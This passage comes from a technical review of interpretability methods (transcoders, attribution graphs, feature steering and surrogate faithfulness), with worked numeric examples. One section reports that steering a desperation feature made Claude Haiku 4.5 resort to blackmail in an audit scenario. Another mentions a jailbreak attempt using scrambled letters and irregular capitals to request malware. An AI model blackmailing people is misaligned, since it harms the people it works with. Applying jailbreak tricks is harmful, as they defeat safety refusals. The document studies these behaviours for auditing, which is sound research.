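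The evidence suggests that the error, unlike random noise, is partly predictable from the activations and has an effect that depends on more than its size. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error of sparse autoencoders with a linear function of the original activations. They suggest that the predictable half contains features that the autoencoder hasn't learned, while the autoencoder introduces the rest. Transcoders have a different training target, so the proportions may not carry over. The errors of Shabalin and Piotrowski's neuron-based models were larger than those of transcoders but did less damage to the predictions.

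The error may contain part of the concept a researcher wants to steer, in which case turning off the concept's features would leave that part in place. This may be one reason Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original activation, not just to zero, before the network's answer changed. When they added a feature that was not already active, they often had to make it much stronger than it normally is. They suspect that their interventions only partly captured the underlying mechanisms.

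Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of the influence on an output begins in these errors. For a patent-office sentence ending in "telephone", 80% of the input to the important parts of the cross-layer model came from features or the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from errors. But features also receive influence from errors and pass it on. When the researchers traced all the influence on the answer back to its origin, only 61% began with the prompt's tokens. The other 39% began in errors, which are constants in the model and remain unexplained. With per-layer transcoders, the share from the prompt was 37%.

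The worst case they report is an attempted jailbreak that asked for password-searching malware in scrambled letters and irregular capitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. In the local replacement model, almost everything active at the scrambled words was reconstruction error, so they could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The reconstruction was probably poor because the text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data. The local model still reproduced the refusal exactly, because the errors it added back contained nearly all the relevant computation. If a researcher wanted to steer the network to resist such attacks, the local model would be least informative on the attack prompts themselves.

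### The missing account of attention

Transcoders replace only the MLP blocks. In the local replacement model, attention still moves information between tokens, but the model takes the attention weights from the recorded run and doesn't explain how they arose.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", where Haiku predicts "Sally". Attention finds the name by locating the word that followed the earlier "Aunt", but the local model shows only that information from the first "Sally" reached the end of the text. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the local model shows that the answer "B" draws on the label of option B, but not how the network recognized 1945 as the right year. Separate experiments found three features that respond to correct answers and strongly affect the choice, probably by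 directing attention, but a steering plan based only on the local model would miss them.

Fixed attention weights can also make the predicted effect of a push completely wrong. Suppose a token gives 90% of its attention to a token that carries the value 1 and 10% to one that carries the value 5. It receives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. If a push changes only the attention weights, making them equal, the token receives 3, but the local model still predicts 1.4. A full replacement model recalculates the attention weights, but from activations that contain the transcoders' errors.

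Ameisen and colleagues tested the local model by applying the same perturbations to it and to the real network, and the two responses diverged over successive layers. They held the attention weights fixed in both, so the comparison leaves out errors caused by changes in attention, which can change during ordinary steering.

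## Predicting a feature's effect from an attribution graph

A local replacement model with 88 active features per token has more than 1,700 active features on a 20-token prompt, and many have little to do with the answer. An attribution graph shows which features affect the answer and by what route. A researcher can use the graph to choose a feature to push and predict the effect.

In Ameisen and colleagues' method, the graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token position, the reconstruction errors, and the most likely output tokens. Each edge represents the direct effect of one node on another.

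### From edges to influence

If a source feature s has activation aₛ, the weight of its edge to a target feature t is

edge(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

The factor w is the strength of the linear path from s to t. To compute it, we follow the decoder direction of s through the residual stream and the attention layers, with the attention weights fixed at their recorded values. We then take the inner product of the result with the encoder direction of t. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so w is the sum of the contributions from every layer it writes to before t reads the stream. If two such layers have inner products of 0.5 and 1, then w is 1.5. If s has an activation of 2, the edge weight is 3.

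One backward pass gives all the edges into one target. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) took between a few seconds and a minute or two to compute each graph for Qwen-3 networks with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They reduced the computation by calculating incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features.

Many effects take more than one step. Suppose feature A has an activation of 2 and an edge of 3 to feature B. B also receives 1 from a reconstruction error, so its activation is 4. If the path from A to output token X has a strength of 1 and the path from B to X has a strength of 2, X receives 2 from A and 8 from B, or 10 in total. Switching A off removes its direct contribution of 2 and lowers B from 4 to 1, which removes another 6 from X. The predicted fall in X is therefore 8, four times the direct edge from A.

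Ameisen and colleagues do this for the whole graph at once. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the target's total input, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the example, A supplies 0.75 of the input to B and 0.2 of the input to X, and B supplies 0.8 of the input to X. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of A on X is the sum over all paths:

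0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.8

If a matrix M holds all the shares, with one row per target, then M² covers the paths with two edges, M³ those with three, and so on. The complete table of influences is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Influence has no sign because it is calculated from absolute values. Suppose the direct edge from A to X were −2 instead of 2. The influence would still be 0.8, but X would receive 6, and switching A off would lower that by only 4. Influence is useful for ranking features, but predicting the direction and size of a change requires the signed edges.

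Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers usually keep only the most influential part of the graph. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

### Completeness and replacement scores

The 80% and 61% given earlier for the "telephone" prompt are the cross-layer graph's completeness score (0.80) and replacement score (0.61). Completeness is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, giving more weight to nodes that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that begins with the prompt's tokens. The per-layer graph had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a much lower replacement score, 0.37.

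Longer paths probably explain most of this difference. If every node in a chain receives 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from errors, completeness is 0.8 at any chain length. But the share that traces back to the prompt is 0.8² = 0.64 after two steps and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 after four. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, both close to the replacement scores. This is only a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

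A high score doesn't mean that the transcoder is accurate. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four types of transcoder on 100 prompts. The JumpReLU version had the largest reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score. This was because it used 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the top-scoring version, which gave influence more paths through features. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph that includes every neuron of the real MLP blocks has a replacement score of 1.0, though it would be far too large to read. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores also rose with the length of the conversation, for reasons that are still unclear.

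Neither score measures what happens when someone changes a feature. A graph could score 1.0 on both and still have edges that wrongly predict the effect of a change, so the edges need a separate test in the real network.

### Pushing a cross-layer feature without counting it twice

To test a feature's predicted effect with a per-layer transcoder, the researcher changes the feature's activation, multiplies the change by the feature's decoder direction, and adds the result to the output of the real MLP block.

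A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its contribution at each of them can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output of layer 2 and 1 to the output of layer 3, and that in the real network, layer 3 produces its 1 in response to the 1 from layer 2. If we add 1 at layer 2, layer 3 responds by adding 1. If we then also add the feature's contribution at layer 3, that layer's total rises to 2, and the combined effect is 3 instead of 2. The excess can grow large over many layers.

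Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the network normally and record the output of every MLP block.
2. Choose a range of layers. For each layer in the range, add the change in the feature's contribution to the recorded output.
3. Run the network again with the MLP outputs in that range held at these values, and let all later layers respond freely.

In the example, layers 2 and 3 each change by exactly 1. But holding the outputs fixed also blocks knock-on effects inside the range, so the measured effect depends on where the range ends. If the range covers the whole network, no MLP block can respond.

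The alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the transcoder's features at each layer in the range, so a change at layer 1 can alter features at layer 2, which then alter those at layer 3. It includes these indirect effects only as the transcoder predicts them, and the transcoder's errors accumulate with each step. Constrained patching is therefore the better test of a graph. Both methods normally keep the attention weights at their original values.

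### Which predictions can fail

Under these conditions, an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. The edge from A to B is the inner product of A's decoder with B's encoder, after fixed linear steps. When the researcher removes A's contribution from the real network, the residual stream changes by the same vector, and B's encoder takes the same inner product. If the patched range extends to the layer where B reads the stream, the measured effect must match the edge's prediction. In the three-node example, removing A must then lower B's input by 3.

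The graph predicts that X will lose another 6 because B has fallen, but B exists only in the transcoder, which approximates an MLP block in the network. If the block responds differently from the transcoder to the changed input, the prediction fails.

Ameisen and colleagues' addition example includes such indirect effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95, and the graph contains one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the features for a sum ending in 5 weakened, while the path for the approximate size stayed mostly intact. The network then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the network answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but not what it would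 change to.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in each graph, patching the feature's own layer and the next two, and measured the relative change in downstream features. One feature's influence on another correlated with the size of this change (Spearman 0.72). Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect. A feature's influence on the output also predicted how much switching it off would change the next-token probabilities, and was a better predictor than the direct edge or the feature's activation alone.

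This is good evidence that a graph can rank candidates for steering, but weaker evidence about what a particular steering intervention will do. The correlation compares only the rank order of the effects and ignores their signs, and some of the agreement probably comes from direct edges, where agreement was almost guaranteed.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) did check signs and sizes, for features of sparse autoencoders. An attribution score correctly predicted the sign of a small push's effect in all 380 cases chosen by a rival score, and the median ratio between predicted and measured sizes was almost exactly 1. The choice of score matters a great deal, since the rival, an estimated coefficient for each feature, was typically 130 to 400 times too large and had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases. Predictions of direction can also hold well beyond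 small pushes, as the attribution score still had the right sign in 379 of the 380 cases when the pushes were 40 times as large.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also builds a graph for the steering vector itself, to trace how adding a concept vector to a network's activations affects whether the network reports detecting it. For each feature, the method multiplies two derivatives: how fast the feature changes with steering strength, and how fast the target changes with the feature. If one unit of strength raises a feature by 0.5, and one unit of the feature raises the target by 4, then one unit of strength raises the target by about 2 through that feature. A single forward pass gives the derivatives of all features with respect to steering strength, so the computation needed for them doesn't grow with the number of features.

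### Why the strength still has to be found by trial

If the edges were accurate, setting a feature to zero would remove its predicted contribution. But as the previous section described, researchers often have to use negative multiples of a feature's original activation, or unusually high activations, perhaps because the chosen features carry only part of the concept. Suppose the real effect of A on X in the three-node example is half of what the graph predicts. Setting A to zero then lowers X by 4, not 8. To lower X by 8, we have to change A by twice as much, from 2 to −2.

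The right multiple of a feature's original activation varies from one feature to another. Ameisen and colleagues studied a research network that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the single feature that promotes an A as the second letter had only a minor effect on the answer, and they had to set it to −5 times its original activation to get a clear effect. This is partly because the feature acts through others, which promote "DA". A group of six features, such as the group for an initial D, can have more effect at the same multiple.

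The graph also leaves out inactive features, and the best feature to steer may be one of them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. A researcher who wants the network to decline more questions would need these "can't answer" features, but they don't appear in the graph for a question about Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about him with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

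The features in a graph may also behave differently on other prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* built a graph for GPT-2 Small on "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the network should complete with a later year. The researchers then varied the starting year and calculated each feature's direct contribution to every possible ending. One feature promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even if the war started in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 06 and 14. Steering with either feature would not simply strengthen the network's ability to compare years.

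### Telling look-alike features apart

To predict a feature's effect on more than one prompt, a researcher needs connections that don't depend on the prompt. The obvious choice is the virtual weight V, the inner product of one feature's decoder with another's encoder, without the activation. But with millions of features sharing one residual stream, many pairs have large virtual weights even though they are never active together, so the connection does nothing on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source i is when the target j is active:

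TWERA = V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. If a feature has a virtual weight of 2 to each of two targets, and its average activation is 3 when the first target is active and 0 when the second is active, its TWERA values for the two targets are 6 and 0.

In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner used these values to predict which features can steer a network. Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes directly, but two features can match on both and still have different effects.

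Their first example is the question "What is the color of grass?", which the network answers with "Green". Two features in its middle layers were active on the same token of the prompt. Both responded most strongly to text about the colour green in computer code, and both promoted words for green. Suppressing the first left the answer unchanged, but suppressing the second changed it to "Red".

The downstream connections explained the difference. The first feature's strongest connections led to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, such as #6dbe5b. The second was connected to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". If the first feature concerns colour codes, it should matter when a question asks for one. The researchers asked for the hex value of green, and suppressing the first feature changed the answer from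 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, because the connections led to a new experiment, in which the feature mattered as expected.

To see whether the method works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt and suppressing the others did not. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to have an effect, and scored the position of the right feature as

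(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and guessing would give 0.5 on average. With only the texts that activated each feature most, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved the score slightly, to 0.446. Adding the downstream features as well lowered it to 0.355.

The improvement from 0.446 to 0.355 moves the right feature's average position in a group of five from about 2.8 to 2.4, where guessing would give 3. With ten groups, moving the right feature from last to first in one of them would change the average score by about 0.1, which is more than the whole improvement. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and the results are evidence of a modest benefit at most.

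With so few candidates, a researcher could also steer with each one and look at the answers. Predictions from downstream connections are more useful when there are hundreds of candidates, or when the behaviour is rare or takes a lot of resources to measure.

Safety audits often involve such behaviour. The same researchers found several similar-looking features related to desperation and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a version of the earlier blackmail scenario. Haiku normally recognizes this scenario as a test and refuses to take part. One feature had downstream connections that suggested feeling desperate and acting on it, while the others were connected to features for discussing desperation. When the researchers added each feature to the activations, only the one connected to acting on desperation made Haiku resort to blackmail. This is a single case, but such a prediction would be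 useful in an audit, since the usual labels gave little reason to prefer one feature over the rest.

TWERA has three weaknesses for this purpose. If one feature strongly suppresses another, the two are rarely active together, so the TWERA value of their connection is close to zero however important it is. Pushing a feature far beyond its normal range may activate target features that it never activates in ordinary text, and their TWERA values would be zero. TWERA also leaves out effects that pass through attention.

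### Using circuits to choose interventions

Researchers have also used attribution graphs to choose which features to steer. A graph can reveal features that a search by activation would miss. In an image generator given the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues selected one set of features that respond to the words "baseball bat" and another that respond to related words such as "batter", "glove" and "hand". The features in the second set were not active on the words "baseball bat", but they were among the strongest influences on the baseball-bat feature in the graph. Mazur and colleagues then suppressed each set separately and both together on a range of prompts.

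Hanna and Ameisen studied whether Qwen-3 networks plan a word before writing it. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", the network has to write "an" rather than "a" before it reaches "accountant". In the graph for the 14-billion-weight network, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the right article less likely, and multiplying them by 5 made it much more likely in cases the network had got wrong. Both effects were largely limited to words that take "an", the rarer article. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

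They also tested the graph's prediction that the planning features act mostly through later features, which an experiment can refute. They held all the other features fixed, so that the planning features could act only directly on the output. Switching the planning features off then did less harm than before, and multiplying their activations made the right article less likely as often as more likely. Most of the effect had therefore passed through later features, as predicted.

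Success rates were lower for more demanding changes. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen took ten sentences with different measure words and replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another. The new measure word appeared in 20% to 52.2% of the swaps, depending on the network, and larger networks generally did better. Blocking the indirect effects roughly halved the success rate. The graphs often contained no feature for the specific measure word, so later MLP blocks were probably performing computations that the transcoders had missed. An intervention can therefore succeed through steps that are absent from the graph.

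For rhyming couplets, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one, using multiples of −3 and 7 respectively, found by hand. The larger networks then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a fair result, given that the largest network rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering.

The rhyming circuit also relies on attention, which the graph holds fixed. Features that mark the approaching end of a line seem to make the network attend back to the previous line and retrieve the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen confirmed this with separate experiments. When they suppressed these features and let attention change, rhyming accuracy in the larger networks fell below 20% on couplets the networks had previously rhymed. Diverting the attention of just five attention heads also lowered accuracy,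 but by less.

Features from these circuits were much less reliable in ordinary prose. Hanna and Ameisen used features that promote particular rhyming words to steer the network as it continued children's stories. They counted an attempt as a success only if the word appeared, the text stayed coherent, and the preceding words had changed to suit it, as in "had a recurring dream". Even the 14-billion-weight network met all three conditions only 10% of the time.

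In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of reasoning mistakes in attribution graphs. They built a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's written reasoning and trained a classifier to detect wrong steps from properties such as the number of active features and their influence. On arithmetic problems, the classifier gave a wrong step a higher error score than a correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method without graphs. On school-level word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. However, only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and catching 95% of the wrong steps meant also flagging 37% of the correct ones, so only about 3% of the flagged steps would be real errors.

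In two cases, they used a graph to correct the mistake. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the network computed 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph contained an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. Setting it to zero made the network add 7 first and reach the correct answer, 147. In the other case, the network evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42, and amplifying a multiplication feature corrected the answer to −41.

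Zhao and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and two chosen cases aren't enough to estimate a success rate. The first correction is also a weak test of the graph's predictions, because a feature in the last layer can affect the next token only through its direct edge. They analyzed a version of Llama with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, so the same changes might not correct the original network.

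## Surrogates that match the output by different steps

Two systems can produce the same outputs by different steps, as different sorting programs do. The steps matter for steering because a push changes the activations partway through the computation, and its effect depends on the remaining steps. A surrogate is mechanistically faithful to the extent that it takes the same steps as the network and so responds to pushes in the same way. Nobody knows the true steps of a large language model, so the clearest examples of unfaithful surrogates come from tiny networks whose computation is known in advance.

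### A memorized data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. On random inputs, the transcoders found the exact solution, which, as in the earlier absolute-value example, has one feature for positive and one for negative values of each number. Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), reappear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature, which contributes

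p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This feature detects p and outputs p. The original layer has no similar feature and processes p like any other input. The transcoder's features for the first three numbers also shifted to stay off when p appeared.

The sparsity penalty causes the transcoder to memorize p. The general solution needs three active features on p and the memorized one needs only one, so memorizing lowers the penalty every time p appears. Olah found that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty determined whether the memorizing feature formed.

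With λ = 1 and b = 2, the memorizing feature has an activation of 1 on p, and the transcoder's output of (1, 1, 1) is exactly right. If the first number in p drops to 0.9, the real layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature's activation also drops to 0.9, so the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Someone using the transcoder to plan a change to the first number would wrongly expect the other two outputs to change as well.

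A per-layer transcoder can stray only so far from the model's steps, because it has to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's input. Olah points out that two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders can stray further, since a feature in an early layer can supply a later layer's output.

### Two steps replaced by a lookup table

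*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer has one neuron,

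i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both XORs are true. All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream.

The researchers trained a per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network perfectly. In the per-layer transcoder, the second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. The cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table, and four of them detected the four inputs that make the whole expression true. These features wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output.

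Take a = 1, b = −1 and c = d = 1. Only the first XOR is true, so i is 0. If we add 1 to g between the two layers, the real network computes 1 + 1 − 1 and its answer changes to 1. The cross-layer transcoder still predicts 0, because it computes the answer before the point where we add 1. Its unused second-layer features might respond to the change, but training did nothing to make that response correct. A researcher relying on this surrogate would conclude that the intermediate values are useless for steering, even though changing one of them can reverse the real network's answer.

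Some critics care about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers consider this too narrow, since repeated addition and long multiplication agree on every input but are different procedures. This disagreement mostly disappears for steering, because pushing on g gives the rest of the network a new input. A lookup table can also fail on ordinary new inputs. Suppose it recognizes (1, −1, 1, −1) with the feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) and the other three true cases with similar features. If a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the real network has e = 2 and outputs 1, but every feature in the table is 0.

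### Why an extra decoder costs so little

Training favours the lookup table because the sparsity penalty charges much less for a feature that writes to several layers than for several features. In the loss that Ameisen and colleagues use, feature i at one layer adds

λ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where aᵢ is its activation and Wᵢ is the list of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the length of Wᵢ is √N, not N. Writing to 16 layers multiplies the length by only 4.

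The tanh function further reduces the penalty for extra decoders, because it levels off. With λ, c and the activation all set to 1, a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of 0.76. Writing to a second layer raises the penalty to 0.89, whereas adding a separate feature in the second layer would bring the total to 1.52. The extra decoder therefore adds about a sixth as much as the extra feature. TopK transcoders count only active features, so they don't penalize extra decoders at all.

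A shallow shortcut usually needs a much larger dictionary, because it has to list cases that a two-step computation would build from parts. Listing them is easy with 16 inputs, but a language model may have far too many combinations. The toy network therefore shows that the loss allows such a shortcut, but not how often one occurs in practice.

One fix is to penalise the sum of a feature's decoder lengths across layers, so that writing to N layers incurs N times the penalty of writing to one. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how activity was spread over the layers. Another fix is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five, an 80-layer network would need about 400 decoders instead of 3,240, so training would also take less compute. However, a feature could still skip steps within its five layers.

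### Shallow circuits in language models

If the loss has this effect in real networks, cross-layer transcoders should do too much of their computation in early layers. The study that introduced the Boolean example trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small with otherwise matching methods. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer version had a similar number in every layer.

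They also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. The contribution to the top output grew steadily with depth with per-layer transcoders, but almost all of it came from features in the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This comparison is weaker because different groups had trained the two sets of transcoders.

Crowding in the early layers could also be legitimate. Cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge repeated amplification into one early feature, and this is how they shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3 on the capital-cities prompt. Merging also guards against broken chains. If a per-layer transcoder lacks one feature in the middle of a chain, the graph can't trace the influence back any further.

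But Ameisen and colleagues found more than repetition in the per-layer graph for that prompt. Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this loop. If the loop exists in the network, suppressing Denmark features in a middle layer should also weaken Copenhagen features in later layers, and nobody could predict that from the cross-layer graph.

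The two kinds of graph can also suggest different ways to steer. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, two groups of features lead to "sell". One promotes forms of that word, and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The model seems to be using general grammar, with some memorization added. In the cross-layer graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere, which suggests pure lookup. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the cross-layer graph.

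They then steered the real network against the verb-list features, and its prediction changed from "sell" to "selling". Someone with only the cross-layer graph would have missed this intervention. The same features had a similar effect on an invented licence, which the network can't have memorized. On new prompts, the features were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 verb lists and in none of 20 controls.

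This is one example, and the cross-layer transcoder may simply have missed a feature. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know the true computation, so the per-layer transcoder may have invented some of the structure. Shabalin and Piotrowski add indirect evidence from cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the real MLP block, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They call this result preliminary, and a feature that combines several neurons could still be faithful.

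### Training on slopes as well as outputs

In the absolute-value example, the transcoder's output on p was right and its response to a small change was wrong. Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for differences between the Jacobian of the real block and that of the transcoder:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. For the first three numbers at p, the two matrices are

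J_MLP = [ 1 0 0 ]  J_TC = [ 1 1 1 ]
    [ 0 1 0 ]      [ 1 1 1 ]
    [ 0 0 1 ]      [ 1 1 1 ]

Six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6 even though the reconstruction error is zero.

Computing both matrices in full for every training input would take far too much computation. But the penalty is equal to the average, over random directions v, of

K ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

where K is the number of dimensions if v has length 1. In the example, a push along the first coordinate gives a difference of (0, −1, −1), with a squared length of 2. The other two coordinates also give 2, and multiplying this average by 3 gives 6 again. In training, a few random directions per input provide an estimate that is right on average. The transcoder thus learns from small pushes, which ordinary training data lack.

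In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorizing feature. The features for the three numbers in p remained slightly distorted.

A transcoder can satisfy this penalty without learning the right mechanism. Suppose a feature has an input weight of 100, an output weight of 0.01 and a very negative bias, so that its activation is only 0.01. The feature adds just 0.0001 to the output and very little to a penalty on activation strength, but it adds 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the slope. Olah observed this trick in the toy model. Penalties that come closer to counting active features discourage it, and one could also penalize each feature's own contribution to the Jacobian.

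Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable, because of superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. If one active concept is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one large singular value for that concept and nine small ones for other concepts that share the neurons. Say these values are 1 and nine times 0.3. A transcoder with one active feature can then reach a cosine similarity with the true Jacobian of at most

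√(1 / (1 + 9 × 0.3²)) = 0.74

Olah regards the small values as an artefact that a transcoder needn't model. That makes sense for explaining what the network computed, but less so for steering. A push along one of the nine minor directions affects the network, and such effects are one way steering can cause unintended changes.

### Agreement in real networks

Nobody appears to have published a test of this penalty on a full language model's transcoders. Several groups have found that the Jacobians agree poorly when they are not used in training.

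In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that larger transcoders for an 18-layer research network predicted its response to a push less accurately. Larger cross-layer transcoders had lower reconstruction error on the same network, so the usual measure of quality can improve while the predicted response gets worse. Part of the difficulty is that each active feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so a transcoder with 88 active features can respond to at most 88 independent directions of push.

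Their alternative replaces features with whole matrices that switch on and off:

f(x) = Σ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The gate φ decides whether transform t is active, and UₜVₜ is a matrix that can respond to many directions at once. For the same number of active units, these mixtures matched the real Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did, and size affected them less. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures also reconstructed the output better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, though Lindsey and colleagues didn't measure Jacobians there. But a transform has no fixed output direction, so a researcher can't turn it up or down as a single concept.

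In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison for Gemma 3 4B, described earlier, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real block had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Without the features that copy single neurons, the similarity was about 0.05.

They also started each feature's input weights near those of a real neuron and then trained as usual. The share of features whose input direction still resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and training converged faster. A further penalty that pulled each feature towards a combination of four neurons gave better Jacobian agreement than standard training but made reconstruction slightly worse. These results cover one layer of one network, but they suggest that standard training often misses a more faithful solution that reconstructs nearly as well.

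A Jacobian describes only the effects of very small perturbations. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local replacement model, its response one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the real network's and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, even a prediction of the ideal length would have an error of 0.36, so almost all of the error came from predicting the wrong direction. Over more layers, the predicted size became much less accurate than the direction, especially with larger dictionaries. They suspect the cause is how the local model treats normalization, which limits the size of activations in the real network.

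### Tracing circuits through real neurons

Keeping the original MLP blocks avoids any trouble that comes from replacing them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces influence between the network's own MLP neurons. This method requires no transcoder training and introduces no reconstruction error, and each unit in the graph exists in the network.

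Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because they expected neuron circuits to be too large. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the network's preference for the right verb when every other neuron was fixed at its average activation. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

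They also asked the instruction-tuned version for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 of 257 influential neurons that had clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Steering changed the top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the Texas group made the network name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, turning down a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. They selected the strength for each group from a range of −4 to 4 times the original activation, so these results confirm what the neurons do but do not confirm a predicted amount.

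Arora and colleagues still linearize the network to calculate influence. They hold the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the gates inside the MLP blocks fixed, much as Golden does in the detached Jacobian. They also halve the gradient wherever the network multiplies two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, each is credited with 3, and the credits add up to the product, 6. But raising either number by 10% raises the product by 0.6, while the halved gradient predicts a rise of 0.3. The influence scores are suited to finding neurons to steer, but a researcher who needs the gain would have to measure it or use the true derivative.

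A graph built from neurons can't contain a memorizing feature that the network lacks, so it avoids one kind of false step. But a small circuit of neurons may still not explain the network's behaviour, because the network runs differently once most of its neurons are fixed.

### Circuits created by pruning

Small circuits found in weight-sparse networks can be misleading. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to find small circuits for simple tasks. A replication also found small circuits that looked easy to interpret, but several of them didn't work the way the original network did.

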